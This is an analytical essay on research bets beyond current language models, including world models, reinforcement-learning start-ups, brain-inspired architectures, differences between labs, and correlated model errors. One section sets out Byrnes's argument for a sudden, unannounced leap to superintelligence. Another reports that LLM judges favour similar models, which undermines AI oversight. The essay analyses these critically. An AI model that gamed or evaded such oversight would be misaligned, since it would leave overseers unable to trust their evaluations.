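LeCun objects to the obvious way of building a world model, predicting the next frames of a video pixel by pixel, on the grounds that most of the detail is unpredictable. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll off the left or right side of a table, and a pixel is 1 if the ball covers it and 0 if not. A model that minimises squared error will predict 0.5 at both possible positions, producing an image of two half-transparent balls.

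Joint-embedding prediction avoids this by predicting a summary of the missing frames. During training:

1. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, s. This list is called a representation.
2. A second encoder turns the hidden part into another representation, s′.
3. A predictor network guesses s′ from s.
4. The training procedure adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference between the guess and s′.

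The representation can leave out unpredictable details. In the example, s′ might record that the ball has left the table but not which side it fell from. However, both encoders could produce the same numbers for every video, which would reduce the error to zero without teaching the model anything. LeCun's group at Meta prevented this by making the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first. After each training step, its parameters θ′ become mθ′ + (1 − m)θ, where θ are the first encoder's parameters and m is just below 1.

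Modern video generators weaken the argument that predicting pixels produces blurred averages, because they can pick one possible future and render it sharply. But they still use computation to generate details such as leaves and wallpaper. An encoder that leaves out detail may drop something a later task needs, such as a small crack in a machine part.

The best-known test is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a predictor that also takes a robot's actions into account. To move a cup, the robot starts with a picture of the desired result. It uses the model to predict the results of many possible sequences of actions, picks the one whose predicted representation is closest to the goal, carries out the first action and plans again.

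In two labs that weren't in the training data, the robot picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. A system that had learned by imitating robot demonstrations succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan each action, while planning with Nvidia's video generator Cosmos took about four minutes. This difference supports LeCun's claim that predicting pixels wastes computation. But the tasks were short, and success depended on where the researchers put the camera. Meta also published a test of whether models can spot physically impossible events in videos. People were nearly perfect on it, while current video models did little better than guessing.

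Two improved successors appeared in March 2026. V-JEPA 2.1 raised the robot's success rate at grasping by 20 percentage points. LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours, so university groups can afford to experiment with the method.

LeCun left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. He chairs it, and Alexandre LeBrun, who founded the health company Nabla, is chief executive. In December 2025 AMI was looking for €500 million (Fortune, 2025). Three months later it had raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office (Bloomberg, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). It had about a dozen employees then (The Decoder, *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*). In September 2026 its head of world models, Michael Rabbat, said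 AMI was still in a "research and building phase" and wouldn't discuss products (ClawBeat, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, 2026). The strongest public evidence for AMI's method therefore still comes from LeCun's old group at Meta.

Other companies use the term "world model" for something much closer to the existing paradigm. *Atlas* (2026), from World Labs, the company founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, introduces a model that generates images, video and 3D scenes. World Labs describes the model as a transformer pre-trained from scratch that improves with more compute. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told 蒋's readers to be wary of the term, because people now use it for whatever current AI lacks. She also doubts that anyone knows whether a model of physical reality would produce general intelligence.

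### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks the main problem is imitation. In a 2025 essay, he and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, argued that AI trained on human data will struggle to go beyond what people know. They want agents to learn over long periods from their own actions, with rewards based on measurable results. A health agent, for example, might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep instead of a person's opinion of its advice.

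One of Sutton's main contributions was a way to learn before the final result is in. An agent estimates the value V of each situation, meaning the total reward it can expect from there on. When it moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives a reward r, it updates its estimate:

V(s) becomes V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

Here α sets the size of the correction, and γ, usually just below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a game position is estimated to be worth 0.5, and the next move brings no immediate reward but leads to a position worth 0.8. With α at 0.1 and γ at 1, the first estimate rises to 0.53. By contrast, reinforcement learning for language models usually grades only the finished answer and applies that grade to every step.

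AlphaZero, from Silver's team at DeepMind, is still the most impressive result of learning without human examples. Starting from random moves and given only the rules, it became better than the leading chess, shogi and Go programs within 24 hours of training in 2017. But it learned from games, and a computer can play millions of those in a day and score each one without error. Nobody has a similarly fast and accurate simulator for running a company or testing a drug.

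Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). Silver wants to build a "superlearner" that finds out everything for itself, from basic movement to scientific discoveries. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin of Sequoia, one of the two lead investors, sum up the method as "No pre-training. No imitation."

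By September, Ineffable had hired Lasse Espeholt to run its computing and engineering strategy and Alexandre Laterre to oversee research engineering, and had arranged to use Google Cloud's chips (Fortune (2026)). NVIDIA is helping it design computing systems for reinforcement learning. Ineffable's announcements so far are mostly about money, staff and suppliers, so it is too early to judge the superlearner.

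The large labs already use reinforcement learning, but they start from a pre-trained language model. That gives them a head start, because a superlearner would have to rediscover much of what people have already written down. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with a language model, used reinforcement learning to practise proofs that a computer could check, and reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Advocates of starting from nothing therefore need to show that imitation eventually holds a system back.

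The case for learning after release is easier to make. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares current models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes. Developers have to retrain a model to add new knowledge to its parameters. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues instead that better notes and longer memories may be useful enough without a new paradigm. Notes can record facts about a customer, but it's less clear that they can teach a model an unfamiliar subject.

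### Start-ups that reveal little

Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence starts from a similar complaint. He told Patel that models generalise much worse than people, and pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. He suspects people learn so quickly partly because they can judge their progress as they go, as an agent with a good value estimate can.

Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in April 2025. Sutskever argues that the company's compute disadvantage is smaller than it looks, because rivals use many of their chips to serve customers. Its funding and its founder's record make it an important project, but he keeps its methods secret, so outsiders can't tell whether its research differs from that of the large labs.

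Jerry Tworek helped build the current paradigm by leading work on OpenAI's reasoning models. He left in January 2026 to do research that he said was hard to do there. The Information reported that month that his new company, Core Automation, was seeking $500 million to $1 billion. It planned to look beyond the transformer and build a model that keeps learning and needs a hundredth as much data. The company had no results to support these goals at the time.

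Tworek's departure is better evidence about the labs than about his new method. He had succeeded with the standard approach and knew what OpenAI would fund, and he decided he had to leave to try something else. OpenAI might still have had good reasons to turn down his ideas.

### Designs that borrow from the brain

Sakana AI, Llion Jones's company, introduced the Continuous Thought Machine in May 2025. In an ordinary neural network, each neuron adds up its inputs and passes on a single number. In Sakana's design, each neuron has a small network that responds to its recent history of signals. The machine runs for many internal steps on the same input. It then measures which pairs of neurons rise and fall together, and uses these patterns to select which parts of the input to focus on and to produce its answer.

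Sakana trained it to find routes through mazes of 39 by 39 squares. By applying it repeatedly, the team could also solve mazes of 99 by 99. On ImageNet, it named the right object 72% of the time, well below what ordinary networks had achieved years earlier. Like those in CogScale, these tests are small and can't show how the design would do with language at a large scale. Sakana raised about $135 million in November 2025 at a valuation of around $2.6 billion, so it has money for larger tests, but much of its other research uses language models.

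The Thousand Brains Project departs further from current methods. It builds on a theory by Jeff Hawkins, founder of the neuroscience company Numenta, that the brain's cortex contains thousands of similar columns, each of which learns models of whole objects. The project's software, Monty, has modules that imitate these columns. As a sensor moves over a mug, each module records the features it detects and their locations on the mug. The modules then vote on what the object could be.

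In 2025 the project reported that Monty could recognise 77 household objects after seeing each from a few angles, with far less computation than a vision transformer. It could also learn a new object without forgetting the old ones, because it stores them separately. These are advantages for a robot that has to learn while it works, but a system that recognises household objects is still far from one that can write programs. The project is now an independent non-profit. The Gates Foundation gave it about $2.7 million over two years, less than 0.3% of what AMI raised.

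### Byrnes's argument for a sudden leap

Steven Byrnes is a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90% (Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*). He makes the boldest claim about what a brain-like approach could do. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that a small team could take a new kind of AI from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly everything, in two years or less. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026) restated the same basic view on 4 December. The argument has six premises.

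1. Language models will never become superintelligent, even with much more reinforcement learning. Byrnes states this without defending it. As an example of what they can't do, he suggests founding a company and building it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

The best objection is that language models already do much of what seemed to need a new kind of AI. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5 had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Byrnes now compares language models to chess engines, which keep improving but won't take over the world. This comparison makes his premise hard to disprove unless he names tasks he expects language models to keep failing. He has proposed one useful test, which is to train a model on data without any linear algebra, give it a textbook on the subject and ask it to extend the ideas. He predicts that the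 model would fail, because its parameters can't change as it reads.

2. Human intelligence comes mostly from one fairly simple learning algorithm. The cortex repeats a similar circuit about 100 million times, and the instructions for building a brain have to fit in a small genome. The same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets.

However, evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, so the algorithm may combine many separate inventions. A system that is simple to describe can also take a long time to build. Thirty pages might cover the essentials of a modern language model, but researchers needed years to work them out. A defender could reply that an engineer who copies a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

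3. Researchers could have overlooked this algorithm despite the money at stake. Byrnes concedes that such oversights are rare for very profitable technologies, but points to wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a $1 million prize.

The hypothesis dates from 1859, and its long history supports his point that a valuable idea can stay hidden for generations. Claude's success with the Jacobian conjecture fits less well with his expectation that language models will help find the next paradigm only as search engines and programming tools do. If language models can do more, the large labs are more likely than a small team to find the next paradigm.

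4. The algorithm needs very little compute. Byrnes guesses that one gaming GPU would be enough, even for training, and that training would take less than a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, from that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. A thousandth of that would cost about $4,300 at the chip prices assumed earlier, so tens of thousands of groups could afford it.

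Early versions of a method are usually inefficient, though. A lab with a large data centre could run a version that needed a thousand times as much compute, and would probably have something valuable long before the method could run on a gaming GPU. The breakthrough would then start at a large lab and take longer.

5. Little work separates a system that can do something new from one that is superintelligent. Byrnes estimates 0 to 30 person-years of research, while the AI 2027 forecast implies millions. Language models get much of their ability by imitating people, which takes them quickly to human knowledge but not far beyond it. His system would work its way up from nothing, as AlphaZero did, and he expects that anything able to stop it would have stopped it earlier.

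But developers wouldn't have to start from nothing. The first AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself, and Go programs took years to get from amateur to champion level. Developers could similarly combine an early brain-like system with a language model and sell the result, so progress would be more gradual. Byrnes replies that imitation would probably make his system worse.

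6. The team would reach superintelligence before it released a product. It wouldn't need revenue to pay for chips, and its engineers would rather improve the system than sell it. Rivals and governments would get little warning.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts a less dramatic change. If language models stopped improving, the large labs would try known alternatives and give the best one their compute, and progress would continue from where it had stopped. DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, so rivals could probably catch up if the new system took two years to mature. They couldn't if it matured in a week, which Byrnes also considers possible.

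The claim that so little work would remain is the hardest to support, and Byrnes has looked for evidence in the history of language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) estimates that, excluding the transformer itself and the corrected advice on model size, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He concludes that researchers get most of the benefit of a new method quickly.

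Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small model that costs $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. He suggests this 600-fold saving could come from hardware that is 6 times cheaper, algorithms that are 5 times better, software that is 2.5 times faster and data that is 8 times better.

These are rough guesses, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. The guesses also leave out reasoning and other improvements that he doesn't count as efficiency, though these account for much of the difference between GPT-2 and a current model. The transformer was a large step in 2017, but it needed years of further work to become as useful as it is now. Byrnes answers that much of this work concerned data and compute, which a brain-like system would hardly need. His estimate of the remaining work therefore depends on his guess about compute, for which there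 is no direct evidence.

Byrnes thinks the new paradigm is probably 5 to 25 years away. Astral Codex Ten uses a simple rule for such forecasts. If a paradigm has lasted *a* years, the chance that a successor arrives within *t* years is *t*/(*t* + *a*). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. The rule leaves out everything else about AI, but it is a fair reply to the assumption that a new paradigm must be decades away.

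### How far outside the mainstream they are

Most of these projects have close ties to the companies they criticise.

| Project | Founder's or leader's earlier employer | Known funding | Link to the current paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Meta | $1.03 billion | V-JEPA 2's encoder is a transformer |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion | Google and Nvidia are investors and partners |
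| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI | $3 billion | Google supplies chips |
| Core Automation | OpenAI | Sought $0.5 to $1 billion | Few details are public |
| Sakana AI | Google (Jones) | About $135 million in its November 2025 round | The Continuous Thought Machine uses attention |
| Thousand Brains Project | Numenta (Hawkins) | About $2.7 million from the Gates Foundation | Few links |

Only the Thousand Brains Project looks much like Byrnes's small, obscure team. The large labs also paid for much of the early work on these ideas. Meta funded V-JEPA 2, DeepMind built AlphaZero, and Google still runs a large programme on world models. Aesop Academy (2026) lists Google among Ineffable's investors, so Google will profit if Silver succeeds and may hear about his progress early.

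The labs therefore know about these ideas, but they have rarely given them as much compute as they give language models, and several people who wanted to go further have left. Investors then gave those people enough money for a serious attempt. At the chip prices assumed earlier, $1.1 billion would pay for more than 600 training runs of 10^24 operations, or about six of 10^26. If these methods fail at that scale, lack of money would be a poor explanation. Still, AMI and Ineffable together raised only as much as Anthropic earns in about ten days at its October 2026 rate.

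The newcomers may also be starting to herd. LeCun complained that "world model" is becoming a buzzword (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). Louis Castricato, who gave up a doctorate on language models to found a world-model company, told O'Brien that fundamental research on language models was basically over. If many people follow him because investors like the term, they will add less variety than one would expect from the number of new companies. AMI and World Labs are keeping their plans secret to avoid attracting rivals, according to ClawBeat, so several companies could spend years on the same failing approach.

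## Where the leading labs make different bets

The large labs, like the start-ups, spend money on different ideas. Some of their differences would give the field an alternative if the current paradigm stalled, while others are only different ways to sell similar technology.

### What the labs share and where they part

The labs differ least in their basic paradigm. Google described Gemini 2.5 as a transformer in its 2025 technical report, and DeepSeek kept the transformer for its newest models (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The labs all use reinforcement learning after pre-training. xAI announced in July 2025 that it had used over ten times as much compute for this stage of Grok 4 as it had before. The labs differ more in architecture, chips, training emphasis and products.

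| Lab | Architecture and chips | Training emphasis | Products and openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Few published details; mainly Nvidia chips, plus its own design with Broadcom | Reasoning, since o1 | ChatGPT; best models closed |
| Anthropic | Few published details; chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia | Programming | Sales to businesses; all models closed |
| Google DeepMind | Transformer with few published details; Google's own chips | Text, images, sound and video together | Search and cloud services; Gemini closed, Gemma open |
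| Meta | Mainly Nvidia chips | Text and images together | Assistants in its social networks; Llama open, Muse Spark closed |
| xAI | Very large Nvidia clusters | Heavy use of reinforcement learning | Grok chatbot; some older models open |
| DeepSeek | Compressed and sparse attention | Separate specialists, then one model that imitates them | Best models open |
| Moonshot | Hybrid attention | Long tasks for AI agents | Best models open |
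| Alibaba | Hybrid attention | General models plus programming versions | Cloud services; most models open |

A difference between labs makes their research more varied only if one lab's choice could fail while another's succeeds. Many of the differences in the table don't meet this condition.

### Google's chips, Genie and text diffusion

Google trains Gemini on TPUs, chips of its own design that it has used since 2015. If Nvidia raised its prices or ran short of chips, Google would suffer less than most rivals. But TPUs also specialise in multiplying matrices, so they favour much the same model designs as Nvidia's chips. Anthropic has also bet on TPUs, announcing in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of them in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars.

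Google's Genie world models are more likely to succeed or fail independently of other labs' bets. Genie generates a scene that a user can move around in, predicting the next image after each key press. Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains that the model simulates effects such as reflections and spilled water without a game engine. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2, it said the aim was to create endless training environments for future AI agents. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, the Genie team says its main interests are robotics and simulating disasters.

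A shortage of good text would hardly affect Genie, which learns from video. However, its errors may add up as a simulation runs, so a robot trained in a Genie world could learn physics that doesn't apply outside it. Genie also partly overlaps with the current paradigm. Genie 2 used a large transformer to predict each image, and if its successors end up supplying tasks for the kind of reinforcement learning that labs already do, Genie's success would extend the current paradigm more than replace it.

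Google hasn't published Genie's budget or team size, but it has kept the programme going for years, releasing Genie 2 in December 2024, Genie 3 in August 2025 and an extension to real places from Street View in 2026. Google also opened Genie 3 to American subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, though *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) still called it an experimental prototype. In 2024, OpenAI similarly described its Sora video model as a step towards simulating the physical world.

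Text diffusion seems to have received less effort. Google previewed Gemini Diffusion in May 2025 and then announced nothing more about it for a year (Willison, *DiffusionGemma*, 2026). In June 2026 it released DiffusionGemma, which anyone can download. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), DeepMind started with Gemma 4, an ordinary language model with 25.2 billion parameters, and retrained it to write 256 tokens at a time. The retraining used less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's original training.

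| | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second for a single user | 303 | 1,479 |
| Average tokens per answer | 7,207 | 4,001 |
| AIME 2026 (school mathematics competition) | 88.3 | 69.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 82.3 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.1 | 69.1 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service tasks) | 43.0 | 28.1 |

At these speeds, DiffusionGemma takes about 2.7 seconds to write an average answer and Gemma 4 takes about 24. DiffusionGemma's shorter answers may explain some of its lower scores, because reasoning models usually do better when they write more. When DeepMind had DiffusionGemma write one token at a time again, its mathematics score rose to 84.2, so most of the loss on that test came from writing in blocks rather than from the retraining.

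The extra speed is most useful to one person running the model on a single chip. A company with many users can keep its chips busy with ordinary models. In DeepMind's tests, ordinary models began to produce more total text at around 32 simultaneous requests. *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) recommends standard Gemma 4 to anyone who needs the best quality.

DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by retraining Gemma 4 because this was much cheaper than training a new model, and it accepted lower quality. DiffusionGemma is therefore a poor guide to what a diffusion model could do with a Gemini model's full training budget. It also inherited Gemma 4's knowledge and probably many of its weaknesses. ByteDance and Nvidia have built diffusion language models too, so several companies are making the same bet on a small scale.

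### DeepSeek's attention and Anthropic's programming tools

DeepSeek took a larger risk by putting a new form of attention into its main model and training the model at full scale, on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compresses its stored record of earlier words, and some layers use only a selection of the compressed entries. With a million tokens of context, it needs 27% as much compute per token as the earlier V3.2 model and 10% as much memory for the stored record.

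Compression risks losing a detail that later turns out to matter. In DeepSeek's own retrieval test, accuracy was stable up to 128,000 tokens and then visibly declined, although it remained strong at a million. DeepSeek calls the design bold but says that "to minimize risk" it kept many parts it had already tested. American limits on chip exports give Chinese labs an extra reason to save compute, so the bet may reflect DeepSeek's circumstances more than a different view of how AI will progress.

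DeepSeek also published the design, which makes it less likely to remain a separate bet. Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax also use sparse attention, so a hidden weakness in it would affect several Chinese labs at once.

Anthropic's early emphasis on programming stopped being distinctive even faster. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit files and run programs on a user's computer. OpenAI released a similar tool 51 days later, Google after 121 days and Alibaba after 148. Alibaba adapted its tool from Google's, which was open source.

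Anthropic hasn't said how much of its training goes into programming, but its early start there probably helped its revenue overtake OpenAI's. Its focus on programming was still a bet on the shared paradigm. If reinforcement learning stopped producing improvements, Anthropic's programming models would stall along with everyone else's.

### The mathematical olympiad

DeepMind and OpenAI once took clearly different routes to the same goal, and outsiders could grade the results. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives secondary-school students six problems worth seven points each and asks for full proofs. In 2024 DeepMind tried the problems with AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. DeepMind trained AlphaProof by reinforcement learning inside Lean (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

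Lean provides a very reliable training signal because it rejects proofs that contain mistakes. But people had to translate the olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of them, whereas students get nine hours in total. Together with a separate geometry program, AlphaProof scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. OpenAI was working on models that reason in ordinary language, and released o1-preview seven weeks after DeepMind announced this result.

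The South China Morning Post reported that Google and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with general-purpose reasoning models that worked in ordinary language. Both scored 35 points, solving the same five problems and failing on the sixth (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Only Google had officially entered, while OpenAI tested its model on the problems itself, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

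The two announcements came two days apart, so DeepMind can't have changed its method in response to OpenAI's result. It had more time to respond to o1. DeepMind would have had a good reason to switch even if OpenAI had never attempted the olympiad, because a reasoning model could read an olympiad problem without a translator and was also useful for many other tasks.

Formal proof still worked well. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that the start-up Harmonic posted Lean proofs for five of the six problems in 2025, and that ByteDance solved four. Harmonic's system solved as many problems as the models from DeepMind and OpenAI did. The general models' main advantage was that labs could improve them for mathematics and other products at the same time.

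By July 2026 the olympiad was too easy to separate the best systems. Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) reports that RedNote, a Chinese social media company, got full marks with its model dots-note-3.0. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that Huawei also announced a perfect score, and that only seven of the 666 students got one. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and the start-up Axiom Math, and said all four got full marks. In two years, the ability to solve olympiad problems had spread from DeepMind to companies that few people would count among the leading AI developers.

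Meanwhile, DeepMind had returned to formal proof. In AlphaProof Nexus, which it presented in May 2026, the general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro writes proof steps in Lean. According to The Decoder, the checker's error messages go back to the model, which then tries again. The system attempted 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved 9, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost per solution was about forty times that.

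*DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus Solves 9 Open Erdős Problems Using Formal Verification* (2026) reports that a basic version of the system, which alternated between a language model and the checker, could reproduce all nine solutions. This suggests that the solutions depended mostly on the general model and less on AlphaProof's more specialised methods. Aarhus University, where one of the researchers works, says the strongest systems for both formal and ordinary-language proofs are now usually agents built on leading language models.

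Other labs have also combined the two approaches. DeepSeek used ordinary-language reasoning with formal checks to get full marks on the 2025 Putnam, a university mathematics competition. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten new mathematical results with a Lean proof for each, and put the total compute cost at about $2,000. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) notes that a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended question.

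The labs used different methods in 2024 but had largely converged by 2026 on a combination that neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had used at the start. DeepMind's work on Lean remained valuable after the company won gold without it. But DeepMind was not alone in preserving the formal approach, since Harmonic, ByteDance and many university mathematicians were also using Lean.

### Strategy and product positioning

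One way to identify a strategic difference is to ask how long a company would need to reverse it. Google would need years to replace its chips, and DeepSeek would have to train a new model to change its attention mechanism. Both differences are strategic, although neither takes the company outside the current paradigm. OpenAI released a similar tool to Claude Code just 51 days after Anthropic did. Anthropic's focus on programming may have been strategic in 2025, but labs now compete in that area mostly on product quality. Putting Grok on X or an assistant in WhatsApp is also product positioning, because it affects who uses a model more than how the company builds it.

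Openness is harder to classify. The downloadable models in Raschka's gallery include OpenAI's GPT-OSS with up to 120 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 4 with up to 31 billion, and Meta's Muse Glimmer with 30 billion. DeepSeek and Moonshot have released models with more than a trillion parameters. American labs mostly give away smaller or older models and sell access to their best ones.

A company can quickly change whether it releases its models for download. Meta built its reputation on downloadable Llama models, then kept Muse Spark closed in 2026. But a company can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, and rivals may go on using the design for years. Openness is therefore a strategic choice, though mainly a commercial one. If DeepSeek failed because other companies sold access to its models more cheaply, while Anthropic prospered with closed models, that would be little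 evidence about whether transformers are the best way to build AI.

Google's Genie is probably the best example of a large lab making a different strategic research bet. If language models stopped improving, Google would already have people who know how to train AI on simulated worlds. Text diffusion would help less, because so far its main benefit is speed.

### One large lab or several small ones

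Google has an unusually wide range of these projects, which supports the view that one large lab can hold a more varied portfolio than several small ones. Its parent company, Alphabet, made about $91 billion of capital investments in 2025. Spending $1.03 billion on a programme, the amount AMI Labs raised, would take about 1% of that. A smaller company with one main product must use most of its compute to keep that product competitive.

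Google's teams can tell one another about approaches that failed without helping a competitor. Its newer projects can build on its older ones, as DiffusionGemma did with Gemma 4 and AlphaProof Nexus did with Gemini. But this reuse makes Google's projects less varied than their number suggests, because a weakness in the language models could affect all the projects that use them.

One objection is that a single company's management could cancel every alternative at once. Suppose the popular approach has a 40% chance of producing a breakthrough and three alternatives have a 10% chance each, all independent. The chance that at least one of the four succeeds is 56%. If one company runs all three alternatives and there is a 30% chance that it cancels them all, the chance of at least one success falls to 51.4%. If three separate start-ups run them instead, each with a 30% chance of closing, the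 chance is 51.7%.

When every alternative is unlikely to succeed, it makes little difference whether they would be cancelled together or separately. A shortage of compute could do more harm. If a large lab kept all three going but their chances halved for lack of compute, the figure would fall to 49%. Google doesn't publish how it divides its compute between Gemini and its other projects, so outsiders can count its projects but can't tell how seriously it is pursuing most of them. David Silver's departure to found Ineffable Intelligence suggests that even Google's portfolio has limits.

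## How alike the labs' models and discoveries are

The labs keep most of their research plans private, but outsiders can compare the models they release. Labs that explore similar research ideas might produce models that get the same questions wrong and solve the same hard problems at about the same time. There is good evidence of both, although models can also be similar for reasons largely unrelated to how a lab does research.

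### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Shared right answers are little evidence of similarity, because any two models that know a fact will give the same answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random guessing |
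|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Almost every pair of models agreed more often than they would have by guessing. Coming from the same company raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face but only 2.2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. The estimated agreement rate there was 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% for two that were each one standard deviation more accurate.

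Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use language models to screen job applicants. Each of 20 employers picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. If the rankings had been independent, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview, but about 20% got none, roughly what five or six independent rankings would have produced. Some of the agreement between rankings was probably justified, because some applicants really were unsuitable.

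### How to correct for accuracy

Accurate models have few mistakes to disagree about, so their results match often even if they have nothing in common. If two models each get 90% of questions right and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. Two independent models with 50% accuracy match on only 50%. A measure called error consistency removes this effect:

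error consistency = (observed match − chance match) / (1 − chance match)

Suppose two models' results match on 90% of questions. If both are 90% accurate, the score is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If both are 50% accurate, it is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80, which indicates much greater similarity.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) improved on this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* with a measure called CAPA. It uses the same formula but counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option. A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Suppose the two 90% models answer 100 questions with four options each and are always certain of their answers. Each misses ten questions, five of which they both miss. CAPA is 0.46 if they choose the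 same wrong option on all five, and 0.20 if they choose different wrong options on all five.

Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rises as models become more capable. They also found that when a language model graded other models' answers without an answer key, it gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a test with known answers. A lab that relied on such a judge could underrate a model that was unusual but better.

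Both studies assume that all wrong options are equally tempting. If one option is a common misconception and the others are absurd, even people who have never met will tend to make the same mistake. Errors in the tests can also make good models look alike. Suppose that 3% of questions have a wrong answer marked as correct, and that the models' real mistakes are independent. Two models that each know 60% of the answers will choose the same option on 36% of the questions that both are marked wrong on. For two models that each know 92%, the figure is 79%, because most of their supposed mistakes are correct answers to faulty questions. CAPA would rise from 0.02 to 0.24 even though the models' real mistakes were still independent. Some of the reported rise in similarity may therefore come from errors in the tests.

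### Similarity in creative writing

Open-ended tasks avoid the problem of faulty answer keys. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined more than 70 models and concluded that they give very similar answers even to tasks with many good answers. In its best-known example, the models' metaphors about time fell into two clusters.

In September, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They did not find the two clusters when they labelled what each metaphor compared time to. They also objected that the original study had measured similarity against answers to unrelated prompts, because any two metaphors about time will have more in common than a metaphor and a recipe, whoever writes them. Some extra similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but they left open whether the hivemind is real. Changing the prompt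 reliably made the answers more varied, so some of the sameness comes from how people ask.

Human writers provide a better comparison when they are given the same tasks as the models. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that did this with creative tasks and found that different models' answers were much more alike than different people's.

### Whether shared training data is the cause

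Sutskever attributes the models' similarity to shared pre-training data, and thinks that later training starts to make them differ. When Patel suggested that companies' training data might not overlap, Sutskever replied that it may overlap more than it seems to.

The first half of this explanation fits the evidence on shared mistakes. Models that learned from the same web pages should have picked up the same errors, whichever company trained them. On Helm, models from the same company are only slightly more likely to share mistakes, which is expected if companies use much the same data. The explanation fits the link with accuracy less obviously, but larger models may absorb more of the shared data, including its errors.

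The studies of shared mistakes provide much less evidence about the second half. They date from early 2025 and include many models from 2024, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, which had far less reinforcement learning than current models. Researchers have apparently not repeated them on today's leading models. If Sutskever is right, models from different companies should have become less alike as labs moved compute into later training.

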